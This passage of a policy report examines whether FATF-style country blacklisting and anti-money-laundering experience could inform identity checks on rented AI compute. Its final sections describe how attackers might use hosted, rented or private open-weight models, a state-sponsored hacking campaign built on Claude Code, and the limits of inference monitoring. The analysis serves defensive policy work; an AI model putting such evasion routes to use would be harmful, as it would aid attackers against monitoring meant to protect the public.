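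Banks may have better information than the FATF's lists, since they already consult dozens of other lists and buy risk reports on individual customers from specialist firms. Governments still comply because they believe being listed will hurt them. A La Trobe University study, *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), describes businesses and civil groups using the threat of economic harm to press their governments for reform.

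Listing probably causes a modest drop in the money flowing into poorer, open economies, smaller than Kida and Paetzold estimate. Fear of being listed probably influences governments more than the measurable cost does. A list for compute might therefore change laws before anyone had proved that it cost a country anything, as long as governments believed it would.

### Complaints about who gets listed

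Governments often complain that politics decides which countries are listed. *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), also argues that member states are politicising what should be a technical process.

Pakistan was on the grey list from 2012 to 2015 and again from 2018 to 2022. The United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed for the second listing. According to press reports, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey objected at first, but China and Saudi Arabia gave way. Pakistan accused India of using the FATF against it, and in 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, reportedly told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 tasks in its plan, but the FATF kept it on the list and added a second plan with seven more. Rivals'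 lobbying may explain when the FATF acted, but the faults were real. Groups on UN terrorism lists had raised money in Pakistan for years, and no court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing until the second listing.

The United Arab Emirates, a financial centre with close ties to Western governments, was on the FATF's list for less than two years, from March 2022 to February 2024. Critics thought the FATF had removed it too soon. In April 2024 the European Parliament blocked its removal from the EU's own list, where it stayed until 2025, so EU banks had to treat the Emirates as high-risk for more than a year after the FATF had cleared it.

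Russia has never been on the current lists. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist it, but the FATF decides by consensus, and members that trade with Russia, including China and India, have not supported the request. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but the suspension did not require banks to treat Russian customers differently.

Morse counted at least 18 official US allies among the listed countries, according to Zerden, which is evidence against the claim that the United States simply lists its opponents. Poor countries have a stronger complaint. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted 87 countries that had ever been listed. Of those on the 2025 list, it put 12 in Africa and only three in the rich world. None of the 18 countries now on the grey list is an FATF member. The entry test is part of the reason, because it counts bad grades across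 the whole system, so a rich country with one severe fault, such as secret company ownership in the United States, is not caught by it.

A compute list that copied this test would have the same flaw, because a country could get a good average despite having a marketplace that rents to anyone. It would be safer to list any country where at least a set share of test orders succeeded without identification, and to publish that share in advance. This would also leave less room for lobbying, though governments would still argue about how assessors chose the providers to test.

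### What could do the banks' work for compute

No group of companies handles nearly all the world's compute transactions the way banks handle payments. After listing a country, governments would therefore have to decide which businesses should become wary of dealing with it, and give them a reason to.

Withholding chips is the option closest to current practice. The United States already requires a licence to ship advanced chips to five countries of its own choosing, and it could apply the same rule to countries on a shared list. The threat would be strongest where investors are building large data centres, because a half-finished data centre without chips earns nothing. It would be weak against a country that has all the chips it wants or buys from Huawei. Withholding chips would also do nothing directly to stop an attacker, since providers in the listed country would keep the chips they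 already have.

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other large cloud companies could also refuse customers in a listed country. They could do this within hours, while a chip shortage would take much longer to have an effect. But hospitals, banks and government offices also depend on these companies, so the refusal would have to be limited to access to AI chips. Even then it could backfire, because researchers and companies in the listed country would turn to local providers for computing power, including the careless ones that caused the listing.

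It would make more sense to cut off the providers' income from abroad. Foreign companies would stop renting chips in the listed country or pay less for them, and international marketplaces would remove machines located there. This is closer to what happens to a listed country's banks. In Velmark, for example, the small providers and marketplaces caused the bad grades, but the three large cloud companies would lose the most if foreign AI developers began to avoid the country. That would give them a strong reason to press parliament to regulate the marketplaces, much as local banks pressed for regulation in Morse's cases. The small providers themselves might hardly notice, especially if their customers paid in cryptocurrency.

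Foreign customers would respond to the list as banks do only if ignoring it were risky. Banks fear fines for handling criminal money, but a company that rents chips from a data centre with lax customer checks breaks no law. Governments would have to create a penalty, for instance by requiring companies to report contracts with providers in listed countries, or by excluding companies with such contracts from public contracts.

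### Certifying countries instead of blacklisting them

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed that states set up an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies. The organisation would write minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had adopted them in law and could enforce them. It would probably also assess how well the standards worked in practice, as the FATF's assessors do. Member states would trade freely in AI with certified countries and restrict AI trade with the rest.

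Trager and colleagues sketched standards under which each country would license three kinds of activity:

- developing and deploying the most advanced models, for example those trained with more than 10^24 operations;
- companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute;
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 data-centre chips.

The licence for data centres includes a customer check, under which operators could not supply computing power to an unlicensed AI company or project. Operators would also have to account for every chip they bought, protect models from theft, and report customers who trained advanced models or used them for high-risk purposes. Countries would also write liability laws to punish irresponsible development.

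Certified countries would use trade to put pressure on uncertified ones. They would ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified country had been used anywhere in the supply chain. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. For the export controls, Trager and colleagues point to the groups of states that restrict sales of missile, nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Members tell one another which sales they have refused, so that a buyer turned away by one can't simply go to another.

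Aviation and shipping already work in a similar way, with UN agencies setting standards and individual countries imposing the penalties. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines. If a country falls short of the agency's standards, the US aviation regulator can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Ports can refuse or detain ships from countries that fail international shipping standards.

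Each country loses some trade by enforcing a list, so governments would prefer to leave enforcement to others. The most original part of Trager and colleagues' proposal addresses this by making the import and export restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would be the default, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to organise others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues admit that a regime this strict would be harder to start, and that if one large market left, others could follow.

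Poor countries could ask the organisation to inspect their companies, which would be cheaper than building their own technical regulators. Their governments would still impose the penalties. This would address the FATF's problem with countries that have few experts, and it is probably the part of the scheme that a compute regime could most easily adopt.

Trager and colleagues were less certain about who should run the organisation. It could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit body or a partnership of governments, companies and civil groups. States with leading AI industries could hold reserved seats on the board, as the most advanced nuclear states do at the International Atomic Energy Agency, but countries without such industries would also need a voice. The great powers all want to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, but their interests in AI regulation differ, and some might use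 inspections to learn rivals' secrets. The organisation would therefore leave most inspections of companies to national regulators. Trager and colleagues thought a summit could start the process and lead to agreement on the structure within six months, though a small group of states might have to begin alone.

The scheme has two weaknesses as a tool against terrorists. First, its example thresholds would exempt small providers, although the organisation could add a simple identity check for them. Second, the import ban would be hard to apply, because customs officers can see where a car was assembled but not whether its designers used a model trained in an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban on buying computing power directly from uncertified countries would be narrower, and companies could use their invoices to check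 that they were complying.

### A shared list or one country's list

After an attack, Washington could name risky countries by itself within days. Zerden reports Morse's view that naming them through the FATF does the United States less political harm, because the criticism comes from a group. The two methods also treat the named country differently.

| | The FATF's shared list | One state's designation |
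|---|---|---|
| Warning | A published evaluation, then normally a year to make repairs | Possibly none; the US chip rule of November 2026 took effect three days after its release |
| Due process | The country comments on drafts and meets reviewers, but can't appeal to a court | Depends on national law; a court may be able to review it |
| Exit | An agreed list of tasks, a visit and a decision by the members | When the state that made the designation withdraws it |
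| Legitimacy | About 40 members agree, though most of the countries they judge have no vote | One government judges others in its own interest |

The shared list has some disadvantages compared with measures taken by a single state. No judge can review an FATF listing, whereas in 2015 a US court suspended a section 311 measure against FBME, a bank that operated mainly in Cyprus, because the Treasury had not given the bank enough notice of the evidence. The Treasury corrected the procedure, and the court upheld the measure in 2017. A single state can also put time limits on its measures, such as the 365-day limit in the abandoned US cloud proposal of 2024.

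A list of high-risk countries can fail if governments don't support the assessor. In 2019 the European Commission published its own list of 23 high-risk countries and territories, including Saudi Arabia, Panama and four US territories. The US Treasury rejected the list, and the EU's member governments unanimously blocked it, objecting that the process had not been transparent and had not respected the named countries' right to be heard. Zerden notes that Morse uses the episode to show how much the FATF's expertise and legitimacy matter.

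The shared procedure would be far too slow to copy unchanged for compute. A country could spend a year under observation and two more on an action plan while anyone could rent chips there without identification. Test purchases would allow shorter deadlines. Assessors could notify the government privately of a bad result, repeat the test after three months, and list the country if it failed again. The country would leave the list after passing two tests in a row, without waiting for a full evaluation.

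Governments could then back the shared list with one state's control over supply, as the PATRIOT Act did when it gave the FATF's list legal effect for US banks. The US chip rules could refer to a compute list instead of the five countries Washington chose itself. Malaysia, one of the five, would then know which tests it had to pass to be removed. Washington would have to accept that the other members could clear a country it still distrusted, and China would have to accept a list whose penalties depended mostly on access to American chips.

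## What the financial rules achieved and what they cost

The FATF's method has largely succeeded in getting countries to pass financial laws, and by 2022 about three quarters had satisfactory ones. The FATF's own grades, and the offers researchers received when they posed as customers, show that firms carry out the required checks much less reliably. It is much harder to establish whether the laws and checks have prevented crime or terrorism, and researchers still disagree about it after more than thirty years.

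A bank can meet the requirements on paper without properly monitoring its transactions. TD Bank's compliance programme had looked adequate, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), but in October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy charges over money laundering. Prosecutors said it had failed to monitor 18.3 trillion dollars of transactions, and the penalties exceeded 3 billion dollars. Almost every large bank in the United States and Western Europe has paid fines of this kind. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) reports that directors were involved in many of the cases and that the fines do not seem to have hurt the banks' share prices.

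### What the banks saw before 11 September

Staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the attacks, reconstructed the plot's finances. Their *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* (Roth, Greenburg and Wille) estimated that the plot cost al-Qaeda between 400,000 and 500,000 dollars. The hijackers spent more than 270,000 dollars in the United States, and at least 50,000 went on Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member whom the FBI arrested before the attacks. The rest, a rough estimate from fragmentary evidence, paid for travel, visas and the organisers' expenses. The total excludes the cost of the Afghan camps where the hijackers trained. After his capture, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, put the cost at about 400,000 dollars.

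About 300,000 dollars passed through the hijackers' accounts at US banks. The banks saw transfers of 5,000 to 70,000 dollars from abroad and deposits of cash and traveller's cheques, followed by many small withdrawals from cash machines. Foreign students use their accounts in much the same way. Mohammed worried that the 70,000-dollar transfer would alert the security services, but the man who sent it from Dubai worked for a computer wholesaler and knew that such companies often moved sums of that size.

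One Florida branch refused to cash a hijacker's cheque for 2,180 dollars because he presented documents with different addresses. It sent other branches a routine warning about possible fraud. No bank reported any of the hijackers to the government before the attacks, and Roth and colleagues concluded that none should have done so, even with hindsight.

The rules adopted afterwards would probably not have changed that, since the hijackers used their own passports. The FBI drew up a profile of the hijackers from their transactions. They came to the bank in groups, called themselves students, spent heavily on flight schools and air fares, and received money from the United Arab Emirates. This profile would only help a bank spot a near-copy of the same plot. A consortium of the largest New York banks worked with investigators for two years on a general financial profile of a terrorist, then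 concluded that they couldn't produce one.

The later rules could also have helped investigators trace hijackers through the bank accounts of known suspects. Before the attacks, the US government had reason to believe that two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, were al-Qaeda operatives in the country. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks. On 27 August al-Hazmi used his debit card to buy himself and his brother tickets for Flight 77, which the hijackers flew into the Pentagon. The hijacker who piloted the plane and the fifth member of the group had both opened accounts at the same time as al-Hazmi and given the same address. Investigators could therefore have traced all five hijackers on that plane from two names. Roth and colleagues point out that nobody can say where the investigation would have gone from there.

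In 2001, an FBI agent looking for a suspect's accounts would have had to ask thousands of banks one by one. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators can now search all of them by name at once. In one terrorism case, investigators knew of two accounts, and such a search found 19 more.

The method depends on banks recording full names, dates of birth and passport numbers, because many people share a name. One financial institution counted 85 Mohamed Attas in New York City. Banks also need records that a computer can search. An official at one regional bank told the Commission's staff that he had to email 28 people to answer each request.

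Roth and colleagues concluded that banks can't recognise terrorists by themselves. Banks are most useful when they keep accurate customer records for investigators who already have a suspect's name.

### Cheap attacks and expensive organisations

Later attacks cost far less. The British government estimated that the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, cost less than 8,000 pounds. France's finance minister put the cost of the Paris attacks of November 2015, which killed 130, at no more than 30,000 euros. According to *FATF Releases Major Update on Terrorist Financing Risks*, a summary of the FATF's 2025 report by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, lone attackers, who need even less, have become more common. The summary also reports the FATF's finding that nearly 70 per cent of the jurisdictions it had assessed had significant shortcomings in dealing with terrorist financing.

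Financial controls may have encouraged attackers to keep their spending low, but the main reason is probably that they use simpler weapons. In 2004, Roth and colleagues thought al-Qaeda could probably still pay for another attack on the scale of 9/11, despite its reduced income.

Large organisations are more exposed to financial rules. Before the attacks, al-Qaeda raised about 30 million dollars a year and gave about 20 million of it to the Taliban. The 2001 plot cost less than 1 per cent of its budget over nearly two years. Al-Qaeda's income fell sharply after 2001, partly because donors in the Gulf became more reluctant to give and Saudi Arabia began to enforce its own rules. Its expenses also fell because it no longer had a government to support. It increasingly sent its money by courier.

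Islamic State had more income to lose, because at its height it sold oil and taxed millions of people in Iraq and Syria. Iraq barred banks in the occupied cities from the national payment system and stopped paying public salaries there, while American aircraft bombed oil tankers and stores of cash. Wagman, the former FATF official, credits the financial system she helped design with bringing down the group's finances. Losing territory probably mattered at least as much, because the group could no longer tax the people who lived there.

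Financial records also help investigators respond to active threats. Roth and colleagues report that on several occasions the FBI located terrorists in a foreign country and prevented attacks there by rapidly tracking accounts. The same tracking helped clear some people who had been wrongly accused. Roth and colleagues give no details of these cases, so outsiders can't judge how much the financial information contributed.

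### How much criminal money governments seize

Researchers who judge the regime by its original purpose, fighting money laundering, are harsher. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, concluded that it affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal money. The figure comes from a simple division. Governments intercept about 3 billion dollars a year, and criminals generate an estimated 3 trillion:

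3 billion ÷ 3,000 billion = 0.1 per cent

Pol also put the annual cost to banks and other businesses at more than 300 billion dollars, a hundred times what governments recover. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the figures and called for scrapping the laws. Earlier estimates of the share of criminal money caught were also tiny. The UN's drugs and crime office put it at 0.2 per cent in 2011, and Europol's highest figure, in 2016, was 1.1 per cent.

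The weakest number is the total amount laundered, because criminals don't report it. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?*, found no credible estimate of that amount, either worldwide or for any one country. Pol acknowledges that the data are poorly validated and the findings cannot be definitive. Still, using the UN's widely quoted range of 800 billion to 2 trillion dollars laundered a year would raise Pol's share only to between 0.15 and 0.38 per cent.

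The amount recovered is also uncertain, because it depends on whether one counts seizures or forfeitures. The state holds seized property while a case proceeds, but owns it only after forfeiture. Over three years, cases brought by the US tax authority's criminal investigators led to seizures of 7.7 billion dollars but forfeitures of only 225 million, so an estimate based on seizures would be about 34 times as high as one based on forfeitures.

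Even a perfect figure for the amount seized would be hard to interpret. As Judge and Kashyap (2024) explain in *Anti-Money Laundering*, a government that deterred most criminals would find little to seize, while one surrounded by crime could seize large sums and still miss nearly everything. Comparing seizures with compliance costs is also flawed, because recovering money is only one purpose of the rules.

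### The missing evidence of benefit

Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014), in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, asked more broadly whether anyone had shown that following the FATF's standards reduces crime. With the IMF's cooperation, they interviewed its staff, closely examined four of its country assessments, and visited Germany, the Netherlands and Mauritius. They concluded that nobody had demonstrated the benefits. The FATF had relied on the plausible idea that countries following its standards would have less money laundering and terrorism.

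The assessments gave reason for doubt. Some very corrupt countries with huge flows of illicit money received grades on core recommendations similar to those of much cleaner countries. Cyprus received fairly high grades, although large illegal flows there had apparently been an open secret for years.

The World Bank, which had carried out assessments by the same method, accepted some of the criticism but objected in *Assessing the Assessors* that Halliday and colleagues had given too little credit to reforms under way since 2010. The most important was the FATF's 2013 decision to grade results as well as laws. Halliday and colleagues had welcomed that decision but doubted that assessors would have the data to make it work. Four years later, Levi, Reuter and Halliday still found that evaluators rarely analysed data seriously. Pol objects that many of the supposed results are only activities,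 such as investigations opened or assets frozen, which a government can increase without reducing crime.

It is hard to judge whether the rules worked, partly because governments never agreed on what they are for. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) reports that officials and prosecutors around the EU named many different goals, including fighting drug crime, confiscating assets, catching tax evaders and complying with the FATF. A policy can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

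*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), the most thorough recent review, found no evidence that money laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. It did find evidence that the control system helps the authorities build cases against criminal enterprises.

### What compliance costs

The most quoted estimates of the cost come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a company that sells compliance software. Judge and Kashyap cite its figure of 274 billion dollars worldwide for 2022, up from 214 billion in 2020. The company bases its estimates on surveys. For a British survey in late 2020, Oxford Economics telephoned the people in charge of anti-laundering work at 301 financial firms. A 2017 survey of 250 executives in five European countries produced an estimate of 83.5 billion dollars a year, according to FF News' *Anti-Money Laundering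 Compliance costs of $83.5 Billion a Year*.

Both the seller and the people it interviews have an interest in a high figure. Banks also use the same staff and software to enforce sanctions and catch fraud, so removing the anti-laundering rules would save less than the total. A 2025 commentary on Wired-Gov put worldwide spending at just over 200 billion dollars for 2023, far below the LexisNexis figure for the year before. Spending in the low hundreds of billions is plausible, but nobody has measured it well.

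Small countries bear a heavier burden relative to their size. Mauritius, with 1.3 million people, had 25 posts in its financial intelligence unit when Halliday and colleagues visited.

Much of the spending goes into producing reports. US firms filed about 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996, 280,000 in 2002 and 3.6 million in 2022. Bures (2012), in *Private Actors in the Fight Against Terrorist Financing*, attributes excessive reporting to banks filing defensively. Judge and Kashyap are less certain of this explanation, because fraud has grown and software has become better at finding it.

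### What the defenders reply

Defenders of the rules point out that investigators use the reports banks file. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed a representative sample of more than 5,000 staff at six law-enforcement agencies about their work between 2015 and 2018. At every agency, a majority had used bank reports to start or assist new investigations, and 72 per cent of respondents overall had used them in existing ones. The tax authority's criminal investigators found a related bank report on the main suspect in more than 83 per cent of the cases they recommended for prosecution.

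These figures show that investigators value the reports, but not how many cases would have failed without them. Banks also report large cash transactions automatically, so many suspects would have a report on file whether or not it helped the investigation. Judge and Kashyap still have no doubt that the regime is better than no rules, but they think it falls far short of what it could be.

Deterrence is harder to show. Roth and colleagues argue that drug traffickers now know it is dangerous to pay large amounts of cash into a US bank, so they smuggle it over the border or split it among dozens of accounts, which is slower and costs more. They think the rules also have a significant deterrent effect on terrorists' fundraisers, but admit that nobody can measure it. Nazzari and Reuter found that laundering has not become more expensive, which counts against the claim about traffickers. Researchers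 lack a reliable record of what professional launderers charge, which would help settle the question.

Because nobody can observe the same country without the rules, even a big case can be read as a success or a failure. In August 2023 Singapore announced a money-laundering investigation involving billions of dollars and several banks. IFC Review's *What Does Success Look Like In The Fight Against Financial Crime?* asks whether this was a success, because the police found the scheme, or a failure, because the banks had let it through.

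The US Government Accountability Office has found that the effect of the agencies' joint work is unknown because the agencies have no common goal and do not collect the necessary information. The Regulatory Review reports that in April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge banks more by outcomes than by procedures and to punish only serious or systemic failures. This could free staff to focus on the riskiest customers, but regulators would still have to decide which outcomes to count.

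### Remittance firms and small countries

Migrants' money transfers were disrupted early on. Soon after the attacks, the United States froze the assets of al-Barakaat, a network that Somalis had used to send money home since their country's banks collapsed. US intelligence suspected that it was funding al-Qaeda. The FBI examined its books with help from the United Arab Emirates but could not establish the link. After the network's American branches sued, the US government returned most of the money it had frozen in the United States.

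Banks then began to drop remittance companies of their own accord, because the companies earned them too little to justify the risk of a fine. In 2013 Barclays set out to close the accounts of several, including Dahabshiil, the main channel for Somalis abroad. Somali migrants were sending home about 1.3 billion dollars a year, far more than the country received in humanitarian aid, and up to 40 per cent of families there received some of it. Dahabshiil obtained an injunction that kept its account open until a trial.

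The security case for these closures is weak as well. *Fighting terror with error* (2006) had already argued that badly designed rules on informal transfers undermined their own security aims. A sender who can no longer use a registered company may turn to a courier who keeps no records.

Lawsuits, and protests by migrants and aid groups, drew public attention to the problem. In October 2014 the FATF said that banks should judge customers case by case instead of cutting off whole classes of them. Two years later it explained that a bank holding an account for a foreign bank does not have to check that bank's own customers. In February 2025 it changed its standards to encourage lighter checks where the risk is low.

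Banks still had a commercial reason to leave. Small Caribbean and Pacific countries have struggled to keep their links with foreign banks, and South Sudan, which could not meet the FATF's standards, has had trouble getting international finance.

### Charities and political opponents

The eighth Special Recommendation, on charities, described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to misuse by terrorists. The United States had some reason for concern, because al-Qaeda did divert donations from Islamic charities. But investigators found it much easier to show that a charity's staff knew extremists than to show that its money reached them.

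After the 9/11 attacks, the US government effectively closed two Illinois charities, the Global Relief Foundation and the Benevolence International Foundation, by freezing their assets. Prosecutors never charged Global Relief. They convicted the head of Benevolence of crimes unrelated to terrorism, and Roth and colleagues consider it unresolved whether Benevolence funded al-Qaeda.

Ordinary charities had to register, report and keep records, and the burden could threaten small ones run by volunteers. Halliday and colleagues added that controls on Islamic charities could deprive poor communities of their most responsive local aid. Charities formed an international coalition and took these complaints to the FATF. In 2016 the FATF stopped describing charities as "particularly vulnerable" and told governments to concentrate on the organisations actually at risk. In 2023 it revised the text again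 to rule out blanket measures and require controls to be proportionate to the risk.

A government can use the same powers to silence its critics. Experienced assessors told Halliday and colleagues that some authoritarian rulers had used the rules to deny opponents bank accounts, watch their transactions and prosecute them for failing to disclose money. In July 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the records of dozens of journalists and campaign groups, and the leak of its list caused an outcry at home and abroad. That December Turkey passed a law that let its interior minister suspend charity officials under investigation for terrorism, and defended the law as a response to the FATF.

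The FATF began studying such unintended consequences in February 2021. When it put Turkey on the grey list that October, it also urged the government not to disrupt legitimate charities. The FATF had noticed the abuse, but its system was better at punishing governments for doing too little than for doing too much.

### What a compute regime should measure from its first day

Counting attacks would not settle whether customer checks on rented chips worked. Suppose that, without any checks, a mass-casualty attack involving rented chips would happen once every ten years on average, and that the checks halve the risk. The chance of twenty years with no attack would then be:

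without checks: e^(−2) ≈ 14 per cent

with checks: e^(−1) ≈ 37 per cent

Twenty years without an incident would be only 2.7 times as likely if the checks worked as if they didn't. Someone who began with even odds that the checks work could become at most 73 per cent confident. The regime therefore needs measures of effectiveness that produce results every year, and officials need to collect the first results before the duty to check customers begins.

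| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| How easily a customer can avoid the check | Place test orders without identification and count how many obtain chips |
| How well providers can find a suspect | Open accounts under invented names at several providers, send out a search request, and record how many accounts come back and how fast |
| Whether evasion is getting harder | Track the price of renting chips without identification against the normal price |
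| Whether reports are useful | Number each report and record whether an investigator opened it, used it or brought charges |
| What the checks cost | Have a national statistics office sample providers' staff hours and spending before and after |
| Whom the checks harm | Log every refusal by country and type of customer, with the outcome of any appeal |

The price comparison tests whether the checks make evasion more expensive, a question that Nazzari and Reuter couldn't answer favourably for finance. If chips available without identification cost no more than other chips after three years, the checks aren't working in this respect. The record of refusals would show, much sooner than a lawsuit, if providers were turning away everyone from Somalia or every human-rights group in one country. An independent body should keep the record, because a government that abuses the checks won't report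 its own abuse.

Halliday and colleagues thought that weighing the costs and benefits of a whole regime was too ambitious, because nobody can say what would have happened without it. They suggested testing its main elements separately. A compute regime could do this by introducing duties in stages. Every provider might have to verify customers from the start, while a randomly chosen half began filing suspicion reports six months before the rest. Officials could then compare the two groups' costs, refusals and useful leads. The comparison would be too small to show an effect on attacks, but it would show whether investigators learned anything from the reports that they could not learn from identity records alone.

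The founding text should also state one goal that everyone can check, such as investigators being able to learn within 48 hours which providers have rented chips to a named person. Each duty could expire after five years unless governments renewed it based on the published figures. The officials who run a regime and the firms that sell it software rarely propose abolishing parts of it, so an expiry date would require them to produce evidence for keeping each duty.

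## Which AI-enabled attacks a compute check would catch

Customer checks on rented chips would help against some AI-enabled attacks but not others, depending mostly on where the attacker's model runs. A small group that wants an AI system's help with an attack meant to kill many people could use a company's model over the internet, run an open-weight model on rented chips or on its own machine, or rent thousands of chips to train its own model.

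An identity check can prevent an attack if the provider turns the group away, or if the group gives up rather than show a passport. It can also help investigators who already have a suspect's name find that person's account and use it to identify other people. The table assumes every compute provider and model company verifies its customers, and that the group's members have genuine documents and appear on no sanctions list.

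| The group | Who could notice | What they would see, and when | What an identity check would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a company's model over the internet | The model company | The account and payment at sign-up, then each question and answer as it happens | Help trace the group if the model company does the check; nothing if only the data centre does |
| Runs an open-weight model on rented chips | The cloud company, reseller or marketplace | A name and payment at sign-up, then chips, hours and network traffic | Help trace the group; prevent the attack only if the group won't identify itself |
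| Runs an open-weight model on its own machine | Nobody, except the shop that sold the machine | An ordinary sale, perhaps years earlier | Nothing |
| Trains its own model on thousands of rented chips | The cloud company, and the state if it requires reports | The order and the company's owners beforehand, then weeks of heavy use | Possibly prevent the attack, and leave a detailed trail if not |

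### A company's model over the internet

The model company sees far more than a bank would. Goemans and colleagues note that in autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic noticed this from how the group used its accounts and closed them.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of supervising inference. It judges verified accounts and request records adequate against users with little skill, partly adequate against moderately capable users and inadequate against highly capable ones. It rates metering each request as adequate against all three groups. These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody rated the methods independently, but they suggest that monitoring what customers do is more robust than checking their identity.

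Records of customers' names are still useful because they last longer than records of conversations. According to the companies' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and could approve customers for shorter storage or none. Google kept questions and answers for 60 days for certain very capable models on its cloud platform, including some of Anthropic's. If a group planned an attack for six months, much of what it had asked a model could be gone by the time investigators arrived, while its account and payment records might remain.

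### How far open-weight models trail

A group that fears a model company's monitoring can use an open-weight model instead. Most 2026 studies estimate that the best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the best closed models.

On Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That is 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Raschka (2026) gives the newest figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counting the days open-weight models took to reach earlier closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo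 was 177.

Hacking ability matters more to an attacker than general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and on longer simulated attacks on company networks. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released just under seven months earlier on the simulated networks. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3, the next version.

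These scores may overstate what open-weight models can do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are generally more robust than open ones with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks don't capture. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) reports that new tests in November by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also suggested that Chinese open-weight models were weaker than previously estimated. But AISI thinks its method slightly understates what open-weight models can do, because its testers did not try to get the most out of them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the programming work that customers pay Anthropic for.

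The size of the gap is weak evidence about biological weapons, the kind of attack that worries governments most. AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its results about anything except hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison, but this measures how willing the model is to answer, not how good its answers are.

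The strongest open-weight models don't run on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H200 chip holds 141:

2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 20 chips

In practice that means three servers with eight chips each. Their combined processing performance is about 3 per cent of the threshold in the US rule of November 2026. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 30 gigabytes at the same precision, which fits on one expensive gaming graphics card.

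### An open-weight model on rented chips

Anyone who wants to run a model as large as Kimi K3 privately will probably have to rent servers, so a provider will learn the customer's name. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, three eight-chip servers cost about $1,150 a day. Smaller models cost much less to run, and some jobs need only a few days. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

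Nothing in the provider's records would distinguish this customer from a start-up testing a chatbot. The check would therefore prevent an attack mainly by deterring people who don't want to leave their names. It would help more once investigators had a suspect to search for, because the account's payment details and network addresses could lead them to accomplices. If they already knew of the suspect, they could find those accomplices before the attack.

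Attackers may have a reason to rent more chips than they need. Goemans and colleagues describe how a weaker model can partly make up for its disadvantage by working longer on each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. The extra text raises the customer's bill, but probably not enough to stand out.

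Many companies also host open-weight models and charge by the amount of text, so their customers don't rent chips. A run of 100 million tokens cost AISI's testers an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' list prices. A rule that covered only chip rental would miss these customers, although the host could check them and, in principle, examine their requests.

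### An open-weight model on a private machine

If the group runs the model on its own machine, no company can check who is using it. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), by a researcher at the RAND research institute, estimates the computation needed to repeat past cases of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and fake images with models of under 30 billion parameters. Consumer-grade hardware could handle nearly all of them. Even the highest estimates required less computing power than ten V100s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and a buyer could find ten second-hand for a few thousand dollars.

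Puri's cases are frauds and propaganda campaigns rather than killings, and he concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are able to carry them out. Small models are improving quickly, though. Using scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models, he found that the size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the best models.

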